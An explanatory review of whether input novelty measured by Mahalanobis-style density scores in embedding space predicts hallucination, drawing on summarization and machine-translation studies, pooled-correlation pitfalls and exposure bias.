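# Does Input Novelty in Embedding Space Predict Factual Hallucination in Language Models?

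## What density scores measure, and what counts as a hallucination

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each token from a probability distribution computed from the text so far. The result is usually fluent, whether or not it is true. A factual hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or lacks support in the evidence it should rest on. Researchers have long wanted a way to flag hallucinations before anyone relies on them. Density scores measure how unfamiliar a text is, based on the model's internal representation of it, and they might also warn of errors if the model is less reliable on text unlike its training data. They reuse numbers that the model already computes, so they add very little computation, and they need no search engine or second model to check the reply. But a score that is good at detecting unfamiliar text may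 still be poor at detecting false statements, so the two abilities have to be tested separately.

### From a text to a distance

As a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers for every token. This vector is the token's hidden state, or embedding, and it reflects the surrounding text as well as the token itself. To get one vector for a whole text, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, average the hidden states from the final layer:

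z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L

Here L is the number of tokens. Averaging makes long and short texts comparable but loses some detail. For example, if two twelve-token questions differ only in the hidden state of one token, their averages differ by a twelfth of that difference.

An embedding means little until there is something to compare it with. That is the job of the reference sample, the set of texts whose embeddings define what counts as familiar. The usual method summarizes the sample by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, a table of how widely the embeddings spread and which entries vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new embedding z is then

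MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, rewrite this formula as a sum over the sample's principal directions. Each term is the squared offset of z from the mean in one direction, divided by the sample's variance in that direction. An offset therefore adds more to the score in directions where the reference texts vary less. If the reference embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, the Mahalanobis distance equals, up to a constant, twice the negative logarithm of the probability density at z, so a high score means that reference embeddings are sparse near z.

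Suppose embeddings had only two entries, and the reference sample had its mean at (0, 0), a variance of 9 along the first axis, a variance of 1 along the second, and no correlation between them. Point A at (3, 0) and point B at (0, 3) are both 3 units from the mean, but A's squared Mahalanobis distance is 3²/9 = 1, while B's is 3²/1 = 9. B's is larger because an offset of 3 is three standard deviations along the second axis but only one along the first.

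The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a background sample, a broad collection meant to represent text in general:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

Give the background sample a mean of (0, 6) and a variance of 9 along both axes, and the two points move further apart:

| Point | Straight-line distance from reference mean | Distance to reference sample (MD) | Distance to background (MD₀) | Relative distance (RMD) |
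|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3²/9 + 6²/9 = 5 | −4 |
| B (0, 3) | 3 | 9 | 3²/9 = 1 | 8 |

A negative value means a text is nearer to the reference sample than to general text, and a positive value means the reverse. Subtracting helps because a real embedding has hundreds of directions or more, and familiar and unfamiliar texts may look alike in most of them. The plain distance adds up every direction, so the uninformative ones can drown out the few that distinguish the texts. Where the reference and background samples have the same mean and spread along a direction, as they do along the first axis here, subtraction cancels that direction's contribution. Subtraction also changes what the score measures. A page of random characters might lie far from both samples and still get a modest relative score, because it is about as unusual for general text as for the reference sample.

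Researchers can apply either formula to the input or to the reply. Ren and colleagues (2022) use models whose encoder processes the source text and whose decoder writes the output. Their input score compares the encoder's average embedding with those of the training inputs. Their reply score compares the decoder's average embedding with those of human-written outputs from the training data. For the reply's background sample, they use text the model generated, partly because this text shows the model's typical failures and so gives a sharper contrast.

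Input novelty, the density score of the prompt or source text, can be computed before the model writes anything, but it describes the input rather than any particular answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scores for a query from scores for a query paired with an answer. If a model gives ten answers to one question, all ten share the same input score, even if four of them are wrong. A score for the reply can differ between right and wrong answers, but it measures how unusual the reply's embedding is, which may or may not correspond to the reply being false.

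### Two kinds of hallucination

Whether a statement counts as a hallucination depends on the source it is checked against. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, separates hallucinations relative to the text supplied with a request from those relative to the model's training data. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the supplied text or adds something the text does not support, as when a summarizer changes a factory's closing date from March to May. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division and describes an extrinsic hallucination as a claim unsupported by knowledge the model should have learned in training. Extrinsic hallucinations also include confident descriptions of things that do not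 exist, such as the stock of an imaginary bookstore. In older research on summarization, "extrinsic" meant that a statement could not be verified from the source text.

Intrinsic hallucinations arise in context-grounded tasks such as summarization, where the supplied text contains the needed facts. Extrinsic hallucinations are the typical risk with closed-book questions, which a model must answer from what it learned in training. This difference is important for input novelty because the score measures the text that contains the evidence in summarization, but only the question in closed-book answering.

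Neither kind of hallucination is quite the same as a false statement. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023. Asked about the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 games, it names the 2021 Tokyo games. This answer is false but consistent with its training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. Conversely, a true answer can be a hallucination. If a document states that the 2024 games took place on Mars, and a user asks what location the document gives, the answer "Paris" is true of the world but unfaithful to the document.

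*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces such disagreements to choices that definitions often leave unstated. According to the paper, any definition has to fix a reference world that settles what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. These choices are simple for summarization because the source document is the reference world, the model sees all of it, and the document overrides any conflicting source. Closed-book tests have no such document, so they need a stand-in. Agnimo and colleagues, for instance, treat Wikipedia as a proxy for what a model should have learned. "Factual hallucination" covers both false and unsupported statements, so the meaning of any result about it depends on how the researchers decided which replies were wrong.

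### Measuring whether a score works

The obvious alternative to a density score is sequence probability, the probability that the model assigns to its own reply. It is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.36. Long replies get low values just because they have more tokens, and perplexity corrects for this by averaging the tokens' log probabilities. Both measures are computed from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, and neither needs a reference sample.

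Comparisons of such scores often use three measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the score tends to be higher for right replies than for wrong ones. The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, measures how much the average quality of the remaining replies improves as one discards those with the highest scores. Perfect discarding gives 1, random discarding gives 0, and a score that does worse than random gives a negative value. Kendall's tau compares two rankings, such as replies ordered by novelty and by quality. It is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Four replies form six pairs, so five agreements and one disagreement give a tau of about 0.67.

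Researchers use AUROC to measure both how well a score separates out-of-domain requests from in-domain ones and how well it separates wrong replies from correct ones. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) uses it in the first sense, as the probability that a request from outside a system's domain scores higher than one from inside. A score could separate the two sets of requests almost perfectly and still have an AUROC of 0.5 for errors, which is no better than chance.

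### Why novelty might predict error

The case for using input novelty as a warning of hallucination rests on four steps:

1. The embedding captures what the answer depends on.
2. The reference sample stands for what the model has learned.
3. An embedding far from the reference sample means that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.
4. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge produces a false statement.

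The general idea is older than language models. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, identified input unlike the training data as an important potential source of error in neural networks, and tested a measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. The modern form of the score comes from image classifiers. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) fitted a Gaussian distribution to a trained classifier's internal features for each class of image, using one covariance matrix for all classes. They then scored a new image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. They preferred this score to the classifier's own probabilities because those can be very high even for an abnormal image, if the image lies far from the boundary between classes.

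Podolskiy and colleagues applied the method to text, in dialog systems that sort a user's request into known intents, such as asking about the weather. One version measures the distance to the nearest intent. Another, for cases without labels, measures the distance to the center of all the training requests. A model that writes free text has no classes, so the formulas above use the version with a single center.

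In classification, a novel input often leads almost automatically to an error. A network that can only answer "cat" or "dog" cannot label an airplane correctly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make this point about inputs from entirely new classes in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. A language model, however, can write any answer, including the right one, and it can also decline to answer, which avoids a false statement. Kang and colleagues argue that a model is more likely to fabricate when it is forced to write about subjects it knows too little about. That seems plausible, but ignorance is not the only cause of error. Bang and colleagues also list contradictory or noisy data and faults in the model itself, and there is no reason for errors with those causes to be confined to unfamiliar inputs.

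A more careful argument for treating distance as a sign of missing knowledge uses the statistical distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data and shrinks as data is added. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity, and more data does not reduce it. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, observe that feature-space distance behaves as epistemic uncertainty should, because it is large for an input unlike the training data and falls once that input joins the training set. *probly* (2026), a library of uncertainty methods, includes their technique and also treats low density in feature space as epistemic uncertainty. Fadeeva and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Polygraph*, a similar toolkit for language models, add that density methods capture only epistemic uncertainty and so can miss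 ambiguous inputs that resemble the training data.

For factual questions, a question's distance from the sample is only loosely related to whether the sample contains the answer. Adding similar texts to the sample reduces the distance, whether or not they contain the missing fact. For example, adding a thousand questions about composers' birthplaces would make the next such question look familiar without supplying its answer.

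Guérin and colleagues criticize the idea that the reference sample represents what the model has learned, describing it as a belief that a network knows exactly what its training set contains. Networks generalize beyond their training sets and also get some familiar cases wrong. With language models, the reference sample also differs from the training set. If a summarizer was tuned on one collection of news articles, a sample from that collection represents the tuning data reasonably well, but not the general training data that came before it. For a general-purpose model, researchers may have to fit the score on data much narrower than the training set. Agnimo and colleagues set aside part of each test to fit the score, so "familiar" means "like the other questions in this test". A later variant includes only questions that the model answered correctly in the reference sample.

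The embedding may also leave out the information that matters. Mukhoti and colleagues discuss feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the same region as familiar ones, and they constrain the network to roughly preserve distances between inputs. Language models generally lack that constraint. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only to tell trucks from cars has no reason to learn what distinguishes a dog from either, so it may embed a dog among the trucks. They add that the directions worth measuring depend on the unfamiliar inputs, which aren't available when the score is fitted. Their argument concerns classifiers, and predicting the next word surely trains a model to represent far more than the difference between trucks and cars. But an embedding averaged over a whole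 question may not preserve the one detail that determines the answer.

### Four combinations of input and reply

A threshold on a density score divides inputs into familiar and unfamiliar, and the reply to each can be right or wrong, so there are four combinations. The score is more useful as a warning when more of the cases are familiar inputs with right replies or unfamiliar inputs with wrong ones. The examples below are invented.

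If a user asks a general-purpose model for the capital of France and it answers Paris, the input is familiar and the reply is correct. The score is low, and no warning is needed. If a summarizer trained on news receives a chat between two flatmates about a broken boiler, the input is unfamiliar, and the model might report that residents have fled a gas leak. In that case the score is high and the summary is false, as the four steps predict.

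Guérin and colleagues object to novelty detection as a safeguard because of the other two combinations. An unfamiliar input can get a correct answer, as when a user spells every word of the question about France backwards and the model still answers Paris. A monitor that relies on the score rejects that answer, which makes the system less useful. A familiar input can also get a wrong answer, as when a user changes only the country in the original question to Australia and the model answers Sydney. The score stays low, so the false answer reaches the user without a warning.

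## A news summarizer given other kinds of text

The strongest early evidence for density scores came from summarization. In a 2022 paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, Ren and colleagues trained a summarizer on BBC articles, then gave it articles from other publishers, Reddit stories and casual chats. They tested separately how well each score recognized the unfamiliar texts and how well it predicted summary quality. The distances separated chats from BBC articles almost perfectly. They also predicted quality fairly well when the researchers pooled all the texts, but hardly at all among BBC articles alone.

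### The experiment

The summarizer was the large version of PEGASUS, a Google model with about 500 million parameters, which is small by current standards. It was fine-tuned on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 XSum training examples as the reference sample and 10,000 pages from C4, a broad collection of web text, as the background sample.

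The unfamiliar texts came from five collections. CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom, the latter drawn from 38 publications, contain news. The others contain informal stories from Reddit (Reddit TIFU), forum conversations (ForumSum) and everyday chats (SAMSum). To check that the news collections were closer to the training data, the researchers computed an index of the words and short phrases that each collection shared with XSum's training articles. The index was 7.3 for other BBC articles, 6.2 for CNN/DailyMail and 1.2 for SAMSum.

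They compared the distances with perplexity and with an entailment score, which a separate model produces by estimating whether the summary follows from the article. They also tried a simple classifier trained to tell the embeddings of BBC articles from those of web pages.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated 400 summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. The summaries included 100 from each of four collections (XSum, CNN/DailyMail, Reddit TIFU and SAMSum). Three workers rated each summary, and the researchers used the median rating.

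### Recognizing unfamiliar text

The first test asked how often a text from another collection outscored a BBC article. The table gives the AUROC for each collection.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, plain distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input, relative distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
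| Input, classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Reply, relative distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Entailment score | 0.440 | 0.469 | 0.709 | 0.638 | 0.743 |

The input's relative distance reached an AUROC of 0.999 on SAMSum. News from other publishers was harder to recognize, and subtracting the distance to the background sample helped most there, raising the AUROC on CNN/DailyMail from 0.651 to 0.828. The reply's distance reached 0.958. Ren and colleagues suggest that the reply's distance did better because poor summaries, such as repetitive or irrelevant ones, look very different from the human-written summaries in the reference sample.

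Perplexity's AUROC of 0.424 on CNN/DailyMail means that the model was typically more confident about its summaries of these articles than about those of BBC articles. Copying may be part of the reason, since copied sentences are easy to predict, and in several of the paper's CNN/DailyMail examples the summarizer copied a sentence from the article almost word for word.

### Predicting the quality of the summaries

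Average ratings fell as the texts became less like BBC news. On a scale with a maximum of 1 (the original ratings divided by 5), they were 0.698 for BBC articles, 0.624 for CNN/DailyMail, 0.450 for Reddit TIFU and 0.376 for SAMSum. The next table gives Kendall's tau between each score and the ratings, first within each collection and then for all 400 summaries pooled. The signs are set so that a positive value means the score works as a warning of low ratings.

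| Score | BBC (XSum) | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | All pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, relative distance | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Reply, relative distance | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Entailment score | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.015 means that the input distance ordered about 51% of pairs of BBC summaries correctly. Over the pooled collections, its tau was 0.336, or about 67% of pairs ordered correctly. The tau for the reply distance rose from 0.053 on the BBC summaries to 0.385 on the pooled collections, slightly above the tau for the entailment score, which requires running a second model.

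Each value within a collection is rough because it is based on 100 summaries. With a sample of that size, chance alone gives a tau beyond about 0.13 in either direction one time in twenty. The input distance therefore shows no clear association with quality within any of the four collections, though a weak one could have gone undetected. The reply distance also shows no clear association among BBC articles, but its values of 0.177, 0.214 and 0.314 in the other three collections are too large to attribute to chance. In those collections, where the text was unfamiliar, summaries with a larger reply distance tended to be worse.

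### Why pooling raises the correlation

Kendall's tau counts pairs. In pooled data, some pairs consist of two summaries from the same collection and others of summaries from different collections, so the pooled value is a weighted average:

τ(pooled) = (share of pairs within collections) × τ(within) + (share of pairs between collections) × τ(between)

Distance can correlate strongly with summary quality across a pooled set of texts even if it cannot help anyone choose between two texts of the same kind. For example, there could be four groups of 100 texts, where every text in each group after the first is less familiar and has a worse summary than every text in the group before it. Within each group, distance and quality are unrelated. The 400 texts form 79,800 pairs. In the 60,000 pairs that join texts from different groups, the less familiar text always has the worse summary. In the other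 19,800 pairs, it has the worse summary half the time, so these pairs add nothing to the correlation. The pooled tau is therefore 60,000 / 79,800, or about 0.75.

The rated summaries also came in four groups of 100, so the published results can be roughly split using the same weights. The split below treats the coefficients as plain pair counts. The last column is approximate because a five-point rating scale produces many ties.

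| Score | Average tau within collections | Implied tau between collections |
|---|---|---|
| Input, relative distance | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Reply, relative distance | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Perplexity | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Entailment score | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Nearly all of the input distance's pooled association comes from differences between collections, so a label naming each text's source would probably have worked about as well. Much of the other scores' pooled value also comes from these differences, since three quarters of the pairs contain texts from two different collections, but those scores are also somewhat informative within collections.

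The same effect occurs with Spearman's rank correlation. Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, derive a similar split for it and show that the between-group part dominates when members of a group closely resemble each other. In one of their constructed examples, strong associations within and between groups have opposite signs and the total correlation is zero.

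Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, found the same problem when they compared automatic measures of factual accuracy with human judgments. One measure, *FEQA* (2020), turns a summary into questions and checks whether the article gives the same answers. Its scores appeared to track human judgments across all the data, but within a single combination of summarizer and dataset, the two were almost unrelated. Pagnoni and colleagues therefore recommend controlling for both the dataset and the summarizer before reporting a correlation.

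A pooled tau also depends on the mix of texts. Ren and colleagues used equal numbers from each collection, which is reasonable for a test but unlikely in practice. If nine tenths of a service's inputs were BBC articles and one tenth were chats, only 18% of pairs would contain one of each. A score that ordered all of those pairs correctly but carried no information within either kind would have a pooled tau of about 0.18.

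The classifier's results are another reason to treat detection and quality separately, because it was better than the relative distance at detecting unfamiliar text but worse at predicting summary quality. Its AUROC for recognizing CNN/DailyMail articles was 0.997, against 0.828 for the relative distance, but its pooled tau with quality was only 0.233, against 0.336. The classifier gave news from other publishers and casual chats similarly high scores, even though the summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles were nearly as good as those of BBC articles. The relative distance scored other news between BBC articles and chats, matching the order of the quality ratings.

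### "All images are copyrighted"

Ren and colleagues singled out a common failure in which the summarizer, given a CNN/DailyMail article, would sometimes write only "All images are copyrighted." It did so for a report about a man who fled police by jumping into a creek in Kansas City and for a story about a potato chip shaped like a skull. Both summaries got the lowest possible rating.

The sentence came from the training data. In *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise*, a study by an overlapping team, Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found that it was the reference summary for 39 XSum training articles, so the summarizer had been trained to produce it. They then inserted lines of computer code between the sentences of BBC articles until code made up half the text. Across the test articles, the number of summaries consisting of this sentence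 rose from 7 to 62, and the number consisting of a single period rose from 1 to 145. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a model given such input can stop responding to the article and produce sequences that were frequent in training.

The researchers identify two ways foreign material could lower summary quality. Code can distort the embeddings of the ordinary sentences around it, which is consistent with the rise in those sentences' distance scores once code was present. The part of the model that writes the summary can also attend to the code itself. When the researchers deleted the embeddings of the foreign tokens before the writing stage, quality usually recovered in part, which suggests that both routes matter.

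Krishna and colleagues also used the relative distance to filter noise out of the input. They scored each sentence separately and removed any that scored above the 99th percentile for sentences in clean articles. They measured the result with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. For a mid-sized PEGASUS model, inserting random web sentences into BBC articles lowered the average ROUGE score from 35.2 to 26.3, and filtering raised it to 32.3. On CNN/DailyMail articles with inserted code, though, filtering lowered the same model's score slightly, from 26.3 to 25.4.

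This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation, because the researchers changed the input and saw the output change. But it concerns junk inserted into familiar articles. A coherent chat between friends is also far from BBC news, although it has no out-of-place sentences to remove.

### Perplexity, combined scores and abstention

Perplexity showed the opposite pattern to the reply distance. Its tau with human ratings was 0.256 on BBC articles, 0.186 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.081 on Reddit TIFU and 0.068 on SAMSum. Ren and colleagues attribute the good result on familiar text to training, which rewards the model for giving high probability to the words of good BBC summaries. That training does not tie high probability to quality on other kinds of text. For example, a model that falls back on a stock sentence, such as the copyright sentence, may give it a high probability because it was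 common in training, regardless of the article's content.

Because the two measures were useful in different places, the researchers combined them. One method ranks all texts by perplexity and again by distance, converts each rank to a percentile, and adds the two. A text at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets 110. The other method is a linear regression that uses perplexity and both distances to predict ROUGE. The sum of percentiles, using the reply distance, had a pooled tau of 0.415, and the regression had 0.422. Perplexity alone had 0.300, and the reply distance alone had 0.385.

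The gain from combining perplexity and reply distance varied by dataset. On BBC articles, the sum of their percentiles scored 0.250, no better than perplexity. On CNN/DailyMail it scored 0.350, about twice as much as either measure. On Reddit TIFU and SAMSum it did worse than reply distance alone, presumably because perplexity added mostly noise there. The combination is most useful when the kind of text isn't known in advance.

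Ren and colleagues use the combined score for what they call selective generation, in which the system shows a reply only if its predicted quality is high enough. The idea of letting a system decline to answer goes back to Chi-Keung Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Chow later derived rules for balancing errors against refusals. *LEMON* (2026) defines selective generation token by token, with a monitor that can stop the model at any point in a reply.

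To evaluate selective generation, the researchers discarded a growing share of the summaries, starting with those of lowest predicted quality, and plotted the average rating of the rest. The combined scores gave the highest average at almost every abstention rate. The system discarded summaries of Reddit stories and chats first, and almost none of the BBC and CNN/DailyMail summaries until it had discarded about 30% of the total.

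Much of the benefit is available without judging individual summaries. The average rating over the four collections was 0.537, and discarding every Reddit story and chat would raise it to 0.661. That is a real gain for a news organization whose summarizer sometimes receives the wrong kind of document, but it would not help an editor identify which of today's BBC summaries are bad.

It is still unclear how best to turn a model's probabilities into a decision to abstain. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that researchers have not fully agreed on a method even when a prompt asks a language model to choose among fixed categories.

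### The same contrast in translation

Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment with an English-to-French translator trained on data from WMT15, a translation competition. They used 100,000 of the translator's training examples as the reference sample and 100,000 examples from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web text, as the background. The ten test sets had 1,000 sentence pairs each and included held-out text from the training domain, news, legal and medical documents, the Koran, film subtitles and Reddit comments. The researchers scored the translations with BLEURT, a trained model that compares a translation with a human one, and did not use human raters.

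Detection again worked well on most of the unfamiliar material. The input's relative distance had an AUROC of 0.957 on the Koran and 0.969 on subtitles. The tau between input distance and translation quality was 0.147 on the held-out text and 0.195 over all the test sets pooled, compared with 0.086 and 0.170 for the reply distance. Within the ten test sets, the average tau was only about 0.07 for the input distance and 0.04 for the reply distance, and both were slightly negative on the Koran and on computing texts.

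Pooling helped here too, but much less than in summarization. One reason is that greater distance did not always mean worse translations. A set of news articles from 2014 looked less familiar than the held-out text, with an AUROC of 0.798, yet its translations were better, with an average BLEURT of 0.731 against 0.674. Legal documents did fit the theory. They had the best translations, with an average BLEURT of 0.781, and did not look unfamiliar by distance. Their vocabulary overlapped heavily with the training data.

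Perplexity was the better single predictor for this translator, with a tau of 0.309 on held-out text and 0.286 over the pooled sets. It weakened on unfamiliar text, for example to 0.222 on the Koran, but never by as much as in summarization. Adding the input distance raised the pooled tau to 0.361. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) likewise found in *RAINPROOF* that a translation system's novelty filter can discard inputs the system handles well.

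### Rated quality is not factual accuracy

These results concern overall quality, and a summary can be poor without being false. Ren and colleagues asked workers to give each summary a single rating, considering how informative, faithful and fluent it was. "All images are copyrighted" deserves the lowest rating because it is useless as a summary, though it may be true of the web page. A fluent, informative summary with one wrong date could still earn a 4. The published ratings do not separate these cases, so they cannot show how much of the association with distance comes from factual errors.

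The separation probably matters for this model. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a survey, reports that human judges found 60.7% of PEGASUS summaries unfaithful on XSum, a collection of BBC articles, compared with 13.3% on CNN/DailyMail. Researchers normally tune a separate version of the model for each collection, so both sets of articles were of a familiar kind. BBC articles were the most familiar texts in the experiment and received the highest ratings, but the model appears to add unsupported details to most of its summaries of them.

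The style of the collection helps explain this. XSum summaries compress a whole article into one sentence, usually in new words, while CNN/DailyMail summaries stay close to the original text. Pagnoni and colleagues examined XSum summaries from models older than PEGASUS and found factual errors in 92% of them. One of the two most common kinds of error was information that wasn't in the article. *FEQA* found that human judges agreed less often about faithfulness on XSum, which suggests that its errors are harder to spot. Workers asked for an overall rating may well have missed some of them.

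The entailment score in Ren and colleagues' detection results is consistent with this. Its AUROC of 0.440 on CNN/DailyMail means that, by this measure, these unfamiliar articles tended to support their summaries slightly better than BBC articles did. If the ratings had measured only faithfulness, CNN/DailyMail summaries might have been rated higher than BBC summaries. Distance would then have predicted the wrong order for those two collections, although summaries of chats and Reddit stories might still have been rated lowest.

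The regression used ROUGE to measure quality, but ROUGE does not solve the problem. *FactPEGASUS* (2022) points out that some of XSum's human-written summaries contain unsupported statements, so a more accurate summary can lose points for leaving them out. Among the XSum summaries that Pagnoni and colleagues examined, the correlation between the single-word version of ROUGE and human judgments of factual accuracy was only 0.15.

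A direct test would replace the overall rating with a judgment of faithfulness alone. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (2023), a study of summarizers given news from different periods, asked annotators whether the article directly supported everything in the summary. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that several teams have added human judgments of this kind to both XSum and CNN/DailyMail. With those labels, researchers could calculate the association between distance and unfaithfulness within each collection.

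## Translation systems outside their training domain

Translation researchers have counted hallucinations separately from other errors, whereas the overall ratings in the summarization study did not separate them. In 2019 and 2020, they found that the share of translations that were fluent but unrelated to the source rose from about 2% inside a system's training domain to about a third outside it. These systems were small and trained on narrow data. Later studies also found hallucinations on familiar text, and showed that discarding unfamiliar inputs does not always improve the remaining translations.

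### Hallucination rates inside and outside the domain

Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English translation system only on medical text, about 1.1 million sentence pairs. They tested it on medical text and four other domains: software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with a human one from 0 to 100. The score fell from 61.5 on medical text to an average of 11.7 on the other four domains.

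The main author rated translations of 100 sentences per domain for adequacy (whether the content matched the source) and fluency, without knowing which system had produced each translation. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent. The translator hallucinated on 2% of the medical sentences and 35% of those from other domains. For example, it translated a German sentence meaning "But be subtle about it" as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment".

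The effect of unfamiliar text depends on the kind of translation system. An older statistical system, which assembles its output from a table of phrases, had almost the same average BLEU as the neural system outside the medical domain (11.8) but hallucinated on only 4% of sentences. Its translations were more often clumsy than unrelated to the source. Müller and colleagues point out that statistical systems have an explicit mechanism for covering the whole source sentence, which neural systems lack.

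Unknown words cannot fully explain the drop in quality. About 20% of the words in the software texts were missing from the training data, compared with 18% in the subtitles, yet the neural system's BLEU was 17.1 on software and 3.4 on subtitles. A version trained on all five domains averaged 35.4 on the same four test sets but scored only 15.9 on the Koran and 18.5 on subtitles, so some of the original drop probably reflects how hard those texts are to translate.

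Like the pooled summarization results, these figures mainly compare whole domains rather than sentences within a domain. If half of a service's inputs were medical and half came from the other domains, flagging every non-medical input would catch 35 of every 37 hallucinations. But 65 of every 100 flagged translations would not be hallucinations, though many of those 65 would have other faults.

### How a decoder loses the source

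Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for the mechanism using the same German-to-English texts. They focused on exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. During training, the decoder predicts each word from the source and the correct preceding words. In use, the preceding words are its own output, which may already be wrong. Together with Müller and colleagues' account of unfamiliar sources, this suggests the following sequence:

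1. The encoder turns an unfamiliar sentence into vectors unlike those it produced in training, so they give the decoder little usable information.
2. The decoder has to start somewhere, and it picks an opening that was common in its training texts.
3. That opening becomes part of the input for the next word. In training, preceding words were always correct, so the decoder learned to rely on them heavily.
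4. Each added word makes a familiar continuation more predictable, and the source has less influence on the result.
5. Nothing forces the decoder to return to the parts of the source it has left out, so it finishes a fluent sentence about something else.

One of Wang and Sennrich's examples fits this sequence. The source text was a Koran verse about not listening to those who deny the truth. The translation system began with "Do not", which matches the source, but continued with "drive or use machines", a phrase that might appear in a medicine leaflet.

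To test the idea, the researchers measured the probability the model gave each word of the correct translations and of random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only in the first few words. After that, it gave both similar probabilities. On medical text, the correct translation's early advantage was much larger, so an unrelated sentence was less likely to become more probable than the correct translation.

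An example with invented numbers shows why the opening is so important. Suppose each of the first three words has a probability of 0.2 in the correct translation and 0.1 in a stock sentence. After three words, the correct translation is 8 times as probable. If each later word of the stock sentence is 10% more probable than its counterpart, the stock sentence becomes more probable overall after 22 more words. With opening probabilities of 0.6 and 0.01, as might happen on familiar text, the correct translation would be 216,000 times as probable after three words, and the stock sentence would need 129 more words to become more probable.

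This also explains why, surprisingly, a system can hallucinate more when beam search keeps more candidates. Beam search keeps several partial translations and extends the most probable ones, so a larger number of candidates lets more bad openings stay long enough to catch up in probability. In one version of the translator, the hallucination rate outside the medical domain rose from 27% with one candidate to 33% with four and 39% with fifty.

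Wang and Sennrich then switched to minimum risk training, which has the model generate its own translations and adjusts it to make the better ones more probable, so it no longer learns only from correct preceding words. The hallucination rate outside the domain fell from 35% to 29% in one version of the model and from 33% to 26% in another, while BLEU on medical text barely changed. The unfamiliar texts were the same before and after, so this is good evidence that exposure bias causes some of the hallucinations. Most of them remained, so exposure bias is only part of the explanation.

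The probability test is limited because the researchers, not the model, supplied the unrelated sentences. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) makes a similar criticism of an earlier study that forced a translation model to continue from random openings. However, *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of Sinhala-to-English translation, still cites exposure bias as one reason for hallucinations in languages with little training data.

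### Hallucinations on familiar text

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, looked for hallucinations without changing the domain or adding noise. They trained a German-to-English translation model on two thirds of a large collection, then had it translate 1.3 million clean sentences from the remaining third. They used several detectors to pick out suspicious translations, and professional translators examined 3,415 of these and found 294 hallucinations. That is 9% of the sample, but the overall rate was far lower because the researchers had chosen translations that looked suspicious. In one hallucination, a sentence about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm became a description of a hotel there.

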